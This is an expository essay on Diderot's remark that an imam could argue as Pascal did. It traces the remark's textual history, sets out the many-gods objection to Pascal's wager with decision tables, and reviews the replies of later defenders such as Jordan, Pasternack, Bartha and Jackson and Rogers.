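# Diderot's "an imam could reason just as well" objection to Pascal's wager

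## What Diderot wrote, and the wager he was answering

Pascal's wager is the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward outweighs any finite cost, however unlikely it is that God exists. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) left it among his notes, which were published in 1670 as the *Pensées*. In a collection published a century later, the philosopher Denis Diderot (1713–1784), editor of the *Encyclopédie*, replied in one line that an imam can say as much for Islam. Philosophers now call the general form of this reply the many-gods objection. It holds that the wager supports rival gods or religions equally well, and so gives no reason to choose one over another. Later writers have raised the same kind of objection to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which the promised reward is finite but enormous.

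### The wager

Anselm, Aquinas and Descartes had all tried to prove that God exists, but Pascal, in *Selections from Pascal's Pensées*, concedes that reason "can decide nothing here" and asks what a person should do in that case. When an imagined opponent protests that it is right not to bet at all, Pascal replies, "you must wager. It is not optional. You are embarked." A person who puts the question off lives as an unbeliever in the meantime.

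The opening argument uses no probabilities. "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." As a table, with the bettor's options in the rows and the possible states of the world in the columns, it looks like this:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Gain everything | No change |
| Wager against God | Misery | No change |

This is a dominance argument, an argument that one act is best because it does at least as well as the others whatever is true, and better in some case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates it with a magician's coin of unknown bias. A bet on heads pays two dollars if the coin lands heads and one if it lands tails, while a bet on tails pays nothing on heads and one dollar on tails. One can see that heads is the better bet without knowing the coin's bias.

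If belief requires a sacrifice, the two cells in the right-hand column are no longer equal, and neither row is best in every case. Pascal's opponent immediately objects, "I may perhaps wager too much." Pascal admits that the believer will have to do without "glory and luxury", though he thinks them no great loss.

Pascal answers with what decision theorists now call expected utility, the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a coin-toss game costs one dollar to play and pays three on heads. With a fair coin, the player is equally likely to end up two dollars ahead or one dollar behind, so the expected utility is (2 × ½) − (1 × ½), or half a dollar, and the game is worth playing. Pascal reasons about lives in the same way. At even odds, someone might stake one life to win two, and would be imprudent not to stake it to win three. But the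 prize in the wager is "an eternity of life and happiness", and an infinite prize makes the bet worth taking even at worse odds.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for any finite values, so the table allows for a costly faith and a pleasant unbelief. (Some readers count damnation as an infinite loss, which only strengthens the case for betting on God.) Let p be the probability that God exists. Infinity times any positive number is infinity, and adding or subtracting a finite number leaves it infinite. Wagering for God therefore has an expected utility of

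∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞

while wagering against God has f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite. It makes no difference whether p is one half or one in a trillion. A person who sets p at exactly zero does escape, because infinity times zero is, on the usual convention, zero. This is the version that most philosophers mean when they speak of Pascal's wager.

Pascal knew that nobody can believe on command, so he advises readers who accept the argument but still cannot believe to act like believers, "taking the holy water, having masses said", until belief follows. These practices are Catholic, but the wager is about whether "God is, or He is not", and nothing in its calculation supports Catholic practice in particular.

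Pascal was aware of the other faiths. In another note, no. 226, unbelievers object that the Turks have "their ceremonies, their prophets, their doctors, their saints", just as Christians do. Pascal answers that this remark may satisfy people who care little for the truth, but that anyone who cares must "look at it in detail". In the wager fragment, when his opponent asks whether there is any way to see the faces of the cards, Pascal points to "Scripture and the rest". So he expected evidence to settle the choice among religions, though the wager taken alone contains none.

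### Diderot's sentence

The remark about the imam is one of seventy-two short numbered entries in Diderot's *Addition aux Pensées philosophiques*. Jules Assézat printed it as no. LIX, together with the *Pensées philosophiques*, in his edition of Diderot's works of 1875. Diderot begins by reporting Pascal: if your religion is false, you risk nothing by believing it true; if it is true, you risk everything by believing it false. Then comes the reply: "Un iman en peut dire tout autant que Pascal." Literally, "An imam can say just as much about it as Pascal." (*Iman* is the spelling in the French text.)

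The familiar English wording, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is "An Imam could reason just as well this way". It is looser than Diderot's original, which has "say" rather than "reason" and compares the imam to Pascal by name. His point is that the imam can repeat the sentence without changing a word, since "your religion" names no particular religion.

Pascal never put it quite like that. In the wager fragment, he bets on God, not on a religion. A closer match is no. 241, where he says he would be more afraid of being mistaken and "finding that the Christian religion was true" than of wrongly believing in it. If Diderot had that note in mind, he left out the word "Christian".

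In either case he was paraphrasing the dominance argument, that the believer risks nothing and the unbeliever risks everything. He mentioned neither probability nor an infinite sum. A single rival religion is enough to defeat this version of the wager. If Islam may be true, and if it condemns those who reject it, then the person who bets on Christianity does risk something, and the top right-hand cell of the first table can no longer read "no change". The expected-utility version is harder to refute, because its defenders can ask how probable each religion is, and Diderot's line doesn't address that question.

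The imam remark is usually misdated to 1746. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites "Diderot (1746)", the year of the *Pensées philosophiques*, but the remark comes from the Addition. The 1746 book also has a no. LIX, in which Diderot says he has read the Christian apologists Abbadie and Huet, grants that the proofs of his religion are great, and denies that they amount to a demonstration. Jacques-André Naigeon, Diderot's disciple and later his editor, first published the Addition in 1770, without Diderot's name, as *Pensées sur la religion* in an anthology called the *Recueil philosophique*.

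The slip is easy to make because Assézat's edition follows earlier ones in placing the Addition straight after the 1746 book, so what looks like one work has two sets of Roman numerals. English readers face another obstacle because Diderot's *Thoughts on Religion*, Mitchell Abidor's translation of the Addition, omits the entry on the imam, which should come between those on eternal punishment and the temptation of Christ.

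The date of the line is less certain. By Naigeon's account, Diderot wrote the sequel several years after the first book and kept it to himself because he could have lost his liberty, and perhaps his life, by publishing it. Naigeon also complained that the editor of the 1770 anthology had obtained an unfaithful and incomplete copy, but Assézat points out in his notice that Naigeon was that editor. Naigeon's testimony therefore needs some caution, and perhaps the text does too, because Assézat suspected him of keeping only the entries that served his cause.

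At least one entry, no. LXXI, probably dates from 1754 or later. In it Diderot asks the scientist La Condamine, who began his public campaign for inoculation that year, why a father may inoculate his son against smallpox but may not kill him to save him from hell.

It is also unclear how much of the collection Diderot invented. Its subtitle, *Objections diverses contre les écrits de différents théologiens* ("various objections to the writings of different theologians"), would suit a digest of arguments already in circulation. Assézat thought readers would find the objections rather commonplace and much the same as those Voltaire constantly repeated.

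### The premise from 1746

The sentence about the imam needs another premise to become an argument, since a Christian might well ask why it matters that somebody else can say the same thing. Diderot had supplied that premise in his earlier book, the *Pensées philosophiques*. No. LV opens with the rule that any reasoning that proves for two parties proves for neither. His example was martyrdom. Fanaticism has its martyrs, as the true religion does, and some of those who died for the true religion were fanatics. One must either count the dead and believe accordingly, or look for other grounds of belief.

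If Pascal's reasoning works, it is a reason to become a Christian. An imam can use the same reasoning to argue for becoming a Muslim, and nobody can be both. By the rule that reasoning which proves for two parties proves for neither, Pascal has given no reason to become a Christian.

Taken strictly, though, the rule is too strong. Suppose a footprint at the scene of a theft fits two brothers and nobody else in the village. It can't show which brother is guilty, but it does rule out the neighbours. Similarly, the wager might be useless for choosing between church and mosque and still be a reason to belong to one of them. Diderot's rule establishes only that an argument two rivals can use equally well cannot decide between them.

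Diderot was fond of this kind of comparison. In no. L of the 1746 book he invites a "pontiff of Muhammad" to heal the lame and raise the dead, but says a syllogism would impress him more. In no. LVI an Egyptian defends the worship of onions by appealing to the learning of its priests, as Christian apologists appealed to the learning of Augustine and Chrysostom. Diderot then quotes Augustine, who wanted to set aside commonplaces that either side can use.

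Diderot wrote more openly by the time of the Addition. In 1746 he still professed submission to the Catholic Church and claimed that, after he had wavered for a long time, the scales had tipped slightly to the Christian side. This let him attack bad arguments for Christianity while professing to believe in it for good reasons. He dropped that cover in the Addition, where he declares in no. XVIII that every religion has been three times proved false.

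### Earlier critics, and earlier imams

Others had attacked the wager before Diderot. The abbé Montfaucon de Villars did so in 1671, a year after it appeared. A longer, anonymous attack was circulating in manuscript by February 1737 and was printed in 1743. McKenna, who edited the text in *Réflexions sur l'argument de M. Pascal et de M. Locke* (2013), thinks it plausible, though not certain, that the philosopher Fontenelle wrote it.

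The piece begins from John Locke's version of the wager, which is pure dominance reasoning. Locke argues that the worst that can happen to the good man if he is wrong is the best that the wicked man can hope for if he is right. A missionary puts this to a Chinese philosopher, who accepts the logic and says he would be a fool to refuse a free ticket in a lottery with one prize, the empire of China, and a hundred million blanks. But he objects that this ticket is not free, because the missionary is asking him to exchange a tranquil life for fasting, scruples and worry. He adds that, by Christian doctrine, only a few even among Christians reach heaven.

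He adds that a bettor must weigh the probability of winning as well as the size of the prize. His example is a bet of one piastre against the whole empire that a child, given the twenty-four letters of the alphabet in type, will lay them out in the right order at the first attempt. McKenna notes that the author got the number of possible orders wrong. The correct number is 24 factorial, about 6 × 10²³, so even an empire is too small a prize to justify the stake.

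An infinite prize would change the calculation, as Pascal's arithmetic shows. But the philosopher also replies that Christian doctrine contradicts itself, and that he is as sure that the life to come is a chimera as he is of geometry, which amounts to setting its probability at zero.

He never says that another religion makes the same offer. He believes in no afterlife, so he has no rival heaven to propose. McKenna comes close to that objection by drawing out the implication that if uncertainty alone made the odds even, every imaginary monster would have an even chance of existing. But this challenges Pascal's even odds, not his choice of religion. Naigeon reprinted the dialogue in his 1770 anthology, the *Recueil philosophique*, so its buyers got both the Chinese philosopher and the imam.

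A chapter that follows the dialogue in one manuscript, at the Arsenal library in Paris, may be a better place to look for an earlier version of the imam objection. It comes from a clandestine treatise, the *Examen de la religion*. According to its title, the chapter examines the argument "that one must always take the safest side", which is the dominance argument in brief.

Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, credits both Voltaire and Diderot with the objection and places both in the mid-eighteenth century. In the reply to the wager that Encyclopedia.pub quotes, Voltaire says he cannot believe Pascal is right until he sees a proof, even if Pascal promises him the empire of the world for agreeing and he wishes with all his heart that it were true. He adds that if scarcely one person in a million may hope for heaven, he has an interest in believing the opposite.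 The quoted reply mentions no rival religion, so Pasternack's attribution to Voltaire is doubtful unless Voltaire raised the objection in another work.

Wagers on behalf of Islam are older than both Pascal and Diderot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the Muslim theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, among the forerunners of Pascal's reasoning, and cites a 1920 study by the Spanish scholar Miguel Asín Palacios of the wager's Muslim precedents. Historians have also found forerunners in Plato and in the early Christian writers Arnobius and Lactantius, and close parallels in Sirmond (1637) and Chillingworth (1638).

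The encyclopedia's entry treats the explicit use of decision theory as Pascal's own contribution, and Diderot left that part out. He gave his imam an older and simpler kind of reasoning. If Asín Palacios was right, al-Ghazali, whom Muslims commonly call an imam, had argued in a similar way more than five centuries before the *Pensées* appeared.

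## The critics' case: every religion can make the same bet

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two readings of the many-gods objection. On one, the wager proves too much. If Allah replaces Pascal's God and every other step stays the same, the calculation gives Islam an infinite expected utility and unbelief a finite one. Reasoning that requires people to join incompatible faiths must contain a mistake. Diderot argues this way, and a critic who does so doesn't have to find the mistake.

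On the other reading, the mistake is in the table. Pascal sorts the possibilities into "God exists" and "God does not exist", and by "God" he presumably means the God of Catholic doctrine. These two columns cover every possibility, but the second includes both a universe with no god and a universe ruled by some other god, and its finite values are right only for the godless one. If Allah exists and saves Muslims, then a Muslim has wagered against Pascal's God and still gains an infinite reward, so for that person the value f₃ in Pascal's table isn't finite.

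A defender can answer the charge that the wager proves too much by pointing to a relevant difference between the religions, perhaps in how probable they are. The complaint about the table takes more work to answer, because the defender has to add a column for every god that might exist and redo the calculation.

### Adding the missing columns

Craig Duncan (2018) works through this calculation in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager: A Defeat, Then a Resurrection*. He starts with a Christian-favoring god, who saves all Christians and nobody else, and a Muslim-favoring god, who saves only Muslims. People a god doesn't save cease to exist rather than suffer torment, so every losing bet has some finite value f.

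| | Christian-favoring god | Muslim-favoring god | No god | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | f₁ | f₂ | ∞ |
| Choose Islam | f₃ | ∞ | f₄ | ∞ |
| Choose unbelief | f₅ | f₆ | f₇ | finite |

If the three columns have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the sum for Christianity is

(∞ × p₁) + (f₁ × p₂) + (f₂ × p₃) = ∞

and the sum for Islam is infinite too. For unbelief all three terms are finite, and so is their total.

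The imam can say as much as Pascal, since nothing in this table favors either of them. But the table still gives an excellent reason to follow one or the other. On its own, Diderot's remark defeats the wager's case for Christianity but not its case for religion, so an unbeliever who quotes it still has reason to work out which faith to join.

Adding infinite punishments doesn't help Pascal. Paul Saka, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, draws up a table in which Yahweh and Allah each give infinite reward to their own worshippers and infinite punishment to the other's. A worshipper of either god faces both an infinite gain and an infinite loss. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so expected utility can't rank the two religions. But if both gods also punish unbelief, the unbeliever has infinite losses in both columns and nothing to offset them.

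Duncan next considers an inclusive god, who saves Christians, Muslims and unbelievers. Adding this god to the decision table gives unbelief an infinite expected utility too. Duncan thinks the wager's defender can plausibly answer that unbelief is still the riskier bet. The unbeliever wins only if the inclusive god exists, while Christians and Muslims also win if the god who favors their religion exists.

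What the unbeliever needs is a skeptic-favoring god, who saves non-believers and denies salvation to believers.

| | Christian-favoring god | Muslim-favoring god | Skeptic-favoring god | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
| Choose Islam | f₄ | ∞ | f₅ | f₆ |
| Choose unbelief | f₇ | f₈ | ∞ | f₉ |

Every row now contains exactly one infinity, and all three choices have infinite expected utility. The unbeliever only has to grant that the skeptic-favoring god has a probability above zero, not believe in it. Many philosophers hold that nothing short of a contradiction has a probability of exactly zero. The wager's defender can hardly object that the probability is tiny, because he has argued that a tiny probability of God is enough.

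Duncan himself rejects this version of the objection because he thinks probabilities must count even when the prizes are infinite. He defends a more modest version.

### Where the rival gods come from

Duncan cites the philosopher Jeff Jordan for the first appearance of a skeptic-favoring god in reply to Pascal. It comes in Leslie Stephen's essay *Pascal*, in *Studies of a Biographer* (1898), which Stephen, an English critic, had given as a lecture the year before. (David Hume had already written, in dialogues published in 1779, that a god who took offence at human folly would spare only the philosophical sceptics, but he wasn't discussing the wager.)

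Stephen begins with a piece of bread that has a slight chance of being poisoned. If other bread is available, that chance is a conclusive reason not to eat it, but it is no reason to believe the bread is poisoned. In the same way, a slight chance of damnation may be a reason to act in a certain way, but Pascal wants his reader to end up believing. Stephen then suggests, as "not a very wild hypothesis", that God may damn people for deliberate self-deception. If God has withheld the evidence, he may be angry with those who manufacture belief without it.

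Stephen needs no second deity, because he questions only what Pascal's God rewards. A reader who finds Allah or Odin hard to take seriously therefore still has to answer his objection. His god also condemns a narrower group than Duncan's does, namely people who talk themselves into faith, as Pascal advises with his holy water and masses, and not those who believe on what seems to be good evidence.

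In *Pascal's Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God*, the philosopher Michael Martin (1983) tries to show that the wager can support disbelief, which is a stronger claim than that rival religions' bets are equally good. He credits Antony Flew and Richard Swinburne with earlier sketches of the idea and develops it with a being he calls the Perverse Master, who inflicts infinite torment on anyone who believes in any supernatural being, himself included, and gives infinite bliss to everyone else.

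| | God exists | Perverse Master exists | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | ∞ | −∞ | finite loss |
| Believe in the Perverse Master | −∞ | −∞ | finite gain or loss |
| Believe in neither | −∞ | ∞ | finite gain |

Martin uses cancellation, the claim that the expected utilities of a possibility and its opposite offset each other. The infinite gain and infinite loss in the top row cancel, as do those in the bottom row, so the decision depends on the last column. He thinks unbelief does best there because worship takes time and money, and people who expect no supernatural help have to face their own problems. He adds that believing a falsehood is bad in itself. He concludes that the wager, properly filled in, is an argument for atheism.

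The arithmetic doesn't support Martin. On the usual rules for infinite utilities, infinity minus infinity is undefined, not zero, so neither the believer in God nor the unbeliever has an expected utility to compare. If the rewards and punishments are instead enormous but finite, they offset each other exactly only if God and the Perverse Master are equally probable, and Martin assumes only that each has some chance of existing. His table seriously weakens Pascal's argument, since expected utility can no longer be used to choose between belief and unbelief, but it doesn't give a reason to prefer atheism.

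Martin does have a good answer to the believer who invents another being to make belief the better bet again. The unbeliever can invent one too, and this can go on forever. Martin adds that the tactic is of little use to believers anyway, since they want to recommend a particular god.

Other critics focused on how many gods there could be. In *Pascal's Wager* (1966), James Cargile proposed, for each real number, a god who prefers contemplating that number to doing anything else. This gives infinitely many possible gods, but rival gods damage the wager only if each offers an infinite reward and a person can't satisfy them all at once. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* points out, not knowing God's favorite number doesn't matter if he saves people who get it wrong.

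In 1991, the philosopher Richard Gale proposed gods that meet both conditions. One gives infinite happiness to all and only those who believe in him and step on exactly one sidewalk crack in their lives. Another requires two cracks, another three, and so on, so no one can satisfy more than one of these gods.

Critics can weaken their own case by admitting too many gods. Graham Oppy, in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* (2018), observes that all of Gale's gods can have positive probability, because one can number them and assign them ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. This is impossible for Cargile's gods, one for every real number, because the real numbers can't be put in a numbered list and no assignment of ordinary probabilities gives each of them a positive share. So anyone who admits all of Cargile's gods has to drop the rule that whatever is possible has some positive probability, which the unbeliever relied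 on to get the skeptic-favoring god into the table. Oppy would allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. But he holds that an infinite reward multiplied by an infinitesimal probability has no defined value, so the wager has no result either.

Oppy also gives the fullest catalogue of conceivable gods, partly following the philosopher Paul Bartha. He sorts them by whom they reward:

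- Jealous gods, such as Pascal's, reward all and only those who wager for them.
- Very nice gods reward everyone, and indifferent gods reward no one.
- Nice gods reward their own backers and the backers of some other gods.
- Perverse gods reward the backers of some other gods but never their own, and very perverse gods reward everybody except their own.
- The members of a jealous cartel reward anyone who wagers on any god in the group, and nobody else.

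Oppy also describes gods who refuse to reward any act that rests on a Pascalian calculation. If one of them rewards virtue instead, betting on this god is useless, because it rewards only people who act well without wagering. Oppy concedes that it may be paradoxical to bring such a god into a discussion of how to wager, but he thinks respect for rationality and integrity is an intelligible motive, more so than whatever moves a very perverse god. Of all the invented gods, this one and Stephen's seem the hardest to dismiss as contrived, because a believer might well expect something similar of God.

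### Religions that people already have

Critics can make this objection using real religions instead of invented ones. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote in 1982 that the only church offering salvation might not be the Church of Rome, but perhaps that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunni Muslims, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. Two of these alternatives are Christian, so Pascal's problem arises even within Christianity. According to the encyclopedia, however, Kali and Odin don't qualify because they don't offer an infinite reward. Several large religions can therefore make Pascal's bet, but not every religion can.

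Pascal's readers knew of many of these rivals. Stephen made allowances for Pascal because Pascal's world was small and the Catholic Church could still seem like the center of history. Saka disagrees, arguing that by the 1600s the French had learned of Islam from the Crusades, Greek and Roman paganism from the Renaissance, other pagans from the voyages to the Americas, and Protestantism from several wars.

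Some defenders give up on Christianity in particular but say that the wager "at least gets us to theism", which is the position Duncan's two-god table leaves them in. Saka replies that not all religions are theistic. He describes a form of Buddhism without a god, in which people who clear their minds attain nirvana and people who fill them with thoughts and desires do not. Belief in God is one such thought, and so is love of God. On this view, a person who takes Pascal's advice misses nirvana by doing so. Saka had already argued the general point in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection* (2001), against Jordan's attempt to restrict the options to traditional religious hypotheses.

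If nirvana counts as an infinite good, the objection no longer depends on invented gods, such as the perverse master or the god of sidewalk cracks, and even a defender who admits only established traditions must answer it. But Saka's Buddhism doesn't help the ordinary atheist as a god who favors skeptics would, because someone preoccupied with everyday concerns won't attain nirvana either. In Duncan's terms, Buddhism adds another row with an infinite prize but leaves the row for plain unbelief finite. It shows that the wager doesn't lead to God, but an atheist who practices nothing still needs Stephen's god, or one like him, to put an infinite prize in the row for unbelief.

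### The Maréchale's question

Diderot returned to the unbeliever's prospects in a dialogue, the *Entretien d'un philosophe avec la maréchale de …*. Scholars usually date it to 1774, and it was first printed on 23 July 1776. A philosopher named Crudeli calls on a marshal and finds only his devout and good-humored wife at home. She thinks of religion as a loan to God at interest, and says that whatever people do, their stake will always be paltry beside the return they expect. Later she raises the wager's question by asking Crudeli what would happen if he were mistaken. Everything he thinks false would be true, she says, and he would be damned, and eternity is a long time to burn.

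Crudeli eventually answers with a fable. A young Mexican, tired from work, sits down on a plank at the edge of the sea. His grandmother has told him of people who came from a land across the water, but he can see that the sea ends at the sky, so he decides that she is rambling. He falls asleep, and the wind carries him out. When he wakes, he suspects that he was wrong, but he isn't troubled, since he has been honest with himself and nobody can ask more than that. He lands on the far shore and meets an old man, the sovereign of the country, whose existence he used to deny. The old man reads in his heart that he denied it in good faith and forgives him, but then takes him by the ear and goes through the faults of his life.

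Crudeli asks the Maréchale whether, in the old man's place, she would have dragged the young man along the beach by his hair for all eternity. She admits she would not.

In the fable, Diderot keeps one god and attacks the assumption that God condemns unbelievers. He is disputing the cell of Pascal's table in which God exists and the person has wagered against him. The remark about the imam does not challenge that assumption, and it is most damaging if Allah condemns unbelievers too. The old man in the fable spares honest unbelievers without punishing believers, so he belongs with Duncan's inclusive god and not with the skeptic-favoring one. The fable is therefore open to the same reply, that belief is still the safer bet.

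The Maréchale more or less makes that reply. She first points out that her justice isn't her husband's, and that her husband's may not be the old man's. Crudeli answers that unless justice means the same for all of them, he no longer knows what it is or how anyone pleases or displeases the old man. This argument is stronger than the fable and close to the one Stephen would make, because a person who doesn't know what God rewards can't tell which bet is safe. The Maréchale is unmoved and says the simplest course is to behave as if the old man existed, even without believing in him. Crudeli adds that a believer shouldn't count too much on the old man's mercy, and she agrees that this is safest. When she asks whether he would submit to the Church's ceremonies on his deathbed, he says he certainly would, and she calls him a hypocrite.

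## The defenders' case: how to choose among rival gods

The critics' table with three gods ends in a tie, because Christianity, Islam and unbelief all have infinite expected utility. To break the tie, some defenders of the wager argue that a bettor may leave out most of the rival gods. Others keep the rivals and argue that the bettor should choose the most probable god, even when every god offers an infinite prize. They then have to explain how anyone could know which god is most probable.

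### Which gods can a bettor ignore?

Jeff Jordan, one of the wager's most prolific defenders, argues that people may reasonably ignore some possibilities that involve no contradiction. His example is a coin landing on its edge, which nobody betting on a coin toss worries about. He puts the gods that philosophers invent for the sake of argument in the same category. According to Pasternack, Jordan calls such gods "maximally implausible" because no living tradition backs them and no earlier generations have examined them. Jordan also appeals to the idea of a live option, a hypothesis that a given person takes seriously enough to consider acting on, and for most people the god of sidewalk cracks is not a live option.

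The coin analogy supports Jordan's case less than it seems to. People ignore the edge because it rarely comes up and because little depends on it. If a bet paid an infinite prize whenever the coin landed on its edge, Pascal, by his own reasoning, couldn't ignore that possibility. Duncan similarly argues that someone with any evidence for a hypothesis can't rationally give it zero probability just by declaring that it isn't a live option for her.

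Pasternack defends the wager but doubts that tradition is worth much as evidence. People traditionally believed that demons spread disease, and the atheists Pascal wants to persuade have no reason to defer to tradition. The first followers of every religion also had no tradition behind them, so by Jordan's rule the earliest Christians should have dismissed Christianity as a made-up hypothesis.

James Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory* (2018), argues that the list of gods depends on who is betting. Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians of 1660, and in Franklin's view they gave only Catholicism and atheism a probability above zero. Franklin compares them to the risk committee of a nuclear power plant, which deals with the risks it has some reason to expect and doesn't hire philosophers to expound a "many catastrophes objection". On this view, a god with no reasons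 in his favor gets a probability of zero and is left out of the decision table.

Saka's point about how many religions the French already knew is also an answer to Franklin. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he adds Judaism to the list and says that anyone who knew of these religions could easily imagine more. Pascal's own note about the Turks supports Saka, since in it the unbelievers bring up Islam. Franklin could reply that knowing about a religion is different from thinking of joining it, and that seems fair.

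But Franklin concedes that Pascal didn't state the options fairly. There were two Catholic options, because the Jesuits disagreed with the Jansenists, Pascal's strict Catholic party. Some Jesuits held that good works done with good intentions might save a person who had wagered against God. That would put a possible infinite prize in the unbeliever's row of the decision table, so Pascal had to ridicule the Jesuit view to keep it out.

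Franklin also says that Diderot was quite right about the imam. He accepts that if the options depend on the person, a Muslim who takes only Islam and atheism seriously should bet on Islam. He sketches a table for an educated Westerner today that gives materialist atheism a probability of 0.7, the religion of one's parents and a vague spirituality 0.1 each, the Hindu school of Advaita Vedanta 0.01, and Mormonism 0.005. He thinks that under the wager such a person should probably investigate religion seriously. Pascal's own advice went further, to taking holy water and having masses said. This is a reasonable defense of Pascal's method, but Franklin gives up the claim that Diderot was attacking, which is that the method favors Christianity.

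In his own reply, Pasternack tries to exclude invented gods using only what people must assume in order to wager at all, without relying on tradition or audience. A god must treat everyone who makes the same choice alike, which rules out tricksters such as the Norse god Loki, since nobody can assign payoffs to betting on them. The choice must also affect the outcome, so betting on a god who saves everyone is pointless. And nobody can sensibly bet on a god whose existence would make their own reasoning unreliable, such as Descartes's evil deceiver.

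The remaining rivals are petty gods, such as Pasternack's example of a god who admits people to heaven only if they wear purple slippers indoors. If slippers really are the most important thing in life, the bettor's sense of value is so poor that she can't trust it to weigh a wager. If they aren't, the universe is unjust, but Pasternack follows Immanuel Kant in holding that practical reason must assume that happiness ultimately goes to those who deserve it.

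Pasternack admits that he hasn't completely refuted the many-gods objection. None of his tests excludes Islam. The one he takes from Kant may exclude too much, because a god who saves people for betting on him and lets honest unbelievers perish doesn't match happiness to desert either.

Pasternack's reasoning also has a gap. Even if a sincere wagerer can't choose a god who forbids wagering, as Pasternack says, such a god, like the one Oppy describes, might still exist, and wagerers would lose if he did. The objection requires only that possibility, so it holds even if nobody can bet on him.

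Jordan's fallback is the ecumenical wager, an argument only for belief in some god or other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the bettor to Buridan's ass, the donkey in the philosophers' story that starves because it can't choose between two equally good meals. Choosing any one religion would be better than choosing none.

The encyclopedia gives two answers. An infinite reward needn't come from a god, since one can imagine a "supreme pleasure machine" that gives it to people regardless of what they believe. And some god might reward only those who don't wager for him, as Martin's Perverse Master does. Jordan would exclude both because neither has a tradition behind it, so the fallback is no stronger than the appeal to tradition it depends on.

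Appealing to tradition doesn't fully solve Jordan's problem. Pasternack points out that universalism, the doctrine that God saves everyone, goes back to early Christian writers such as Origen and has had followers among the Quakers and Unitarians. The God of universalism, like Duncan's inclusive god, gives unbelief an infinite expected utility too. Belief may still be the safer bet, but comparing expected utilities alone can't show that.

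### Do probabilities matter when every prize is infinite?

Duncan tests this with two lottery tickets. An urn holds a million marbles, one white and the rest black. A ticket called SAFE BET pays a million dollars if someone draws a black marble, and one called LONG SHOT pays the same if the marble is white. Anyone would take SAFE BET. If the prize is a trillion units of happiness, the choice is even clearer. Finally, Duncan makes the prize infinite:

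SAFE BET: 0.999999 × ∞ = ∞

LONG SHOT: 0.000001 × ∞ = ∞

The two tickets now have the same expected utility, but Duncan thinks it is absurd to call them equally good. If he is right, a critic who relies on a barely possible skeptic-favoring god is like someone who claims that a LONG SHOT ticket is as good as any other.

Mixed strategies, which leave the decision to a chance device, create similar ties even with only one god. Someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads has an expected utility of ½ × ∞ = ∞, the same as someone who wagers outright.

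In 1994 the philosopher George Schlesinger proposed a probability tie-break as a remedy for both problems. Under this rule, one should choose, among acts of infinite expected utility, the act most likely to bring the infinite reward. The rule favors SAFE BET over LONG SHOT, and wagering outright over tossing a coin. In the table of rival gods, the skeptic-favoring god now supports unbelief only if he is at least as probable as the Christian-favoring and Muslim-favoring gods, not merely possible.

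The rule is hard to dispute, but Roy Sorensen called it ad hoc, and Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, agrees that it needs a foundation. For finite prizes, it is one of the standard axioms from which decision theorists derive expected utility maximization. Several of those axioms, including this one, fail when a prize is infinite, so a defender can't simply rely on the standard theory.

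Bartha's solution is to stop giving salvation a utility of its own and to work only with ratios. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, a recent survey, give his basic quantity as

U(A, B; Z) = (U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z))

This measures how good A is compared with B, starting from a base point Z. If Z is an ordinary life without salvation, then salvation is infinitely good compared with a worldly pleasure, as Pascal wanted. But compared with salvation, a nine-in-ten chance of it is worth 0.9 and a one-in-ten chance is worth 0.1, so a bettor should take the better chance, and no special rule for ties is needed.

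An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine acknowledges a catch. Calling salvation infinitely better than something else means that a person would give up the other thing for any chance of salvation, however small. Anyone with such preferences is already committed to wagering, so she can learn from the argument what her preferences imply, but it can't give them to somebody who lacks them. The philosopher Howard Sobel, whom Franklin quotes, thought many people would not cut off an arm for just any chance of eternal bliss, "no matter how small".

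Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, instead assume that a person can be happy forever but can't feel infinite happiness at any one moment. They compare the value of afterlives over longer and longer finite periods and take the limit of the ratio. A heaven with 100 units of happiness a day is a hundred times better than a heaven with one unit a day over any finite period, so the limit is 100 to 1. To allow for uncertainty, they multiply each value by the probability the person assigns to the corresponding worldview.

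In their example, a man called Peter is choosing among eight worldviews. The figures for rewards and penalties are invented, and the last column shows how the options compare in the limit.

| Worldview | Peter's probability | Reward per period | Penalty for choosing wrongly | Duration | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 100 years | 2 |
| Universalism | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | infinite | 2 |
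| Plato's afterlife | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 years | 2 |
| Buddhism | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 100 trillion years | 2 |
| Mormonism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | infinite | 4 |
| Hinduism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | infinite | 4 |
| Islam | 0.03 | 10 | 20 | infinite | 5 |
| Christianity | 0.01 | 10 | 20 | infinite | 3 |

Atheism is well ahead over a hundred years, and Buddhism is well ahead over a hundred trillion. As the period grows without limit, the finite rewards and penalties stop mattering, and on these figures Peter should become a Muslim, as the imam would argue.

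This doesn't trouble Jackson and Rogers, because they set out to show only that infinite rewards and punishments deserve attention, not that Christianity is the best bet. They also concede that the method may favor atheism. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober had suggested that undiscovered laws of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure and theists eternal pain, and by this method someone who finds that likely enough should remain an atheist.

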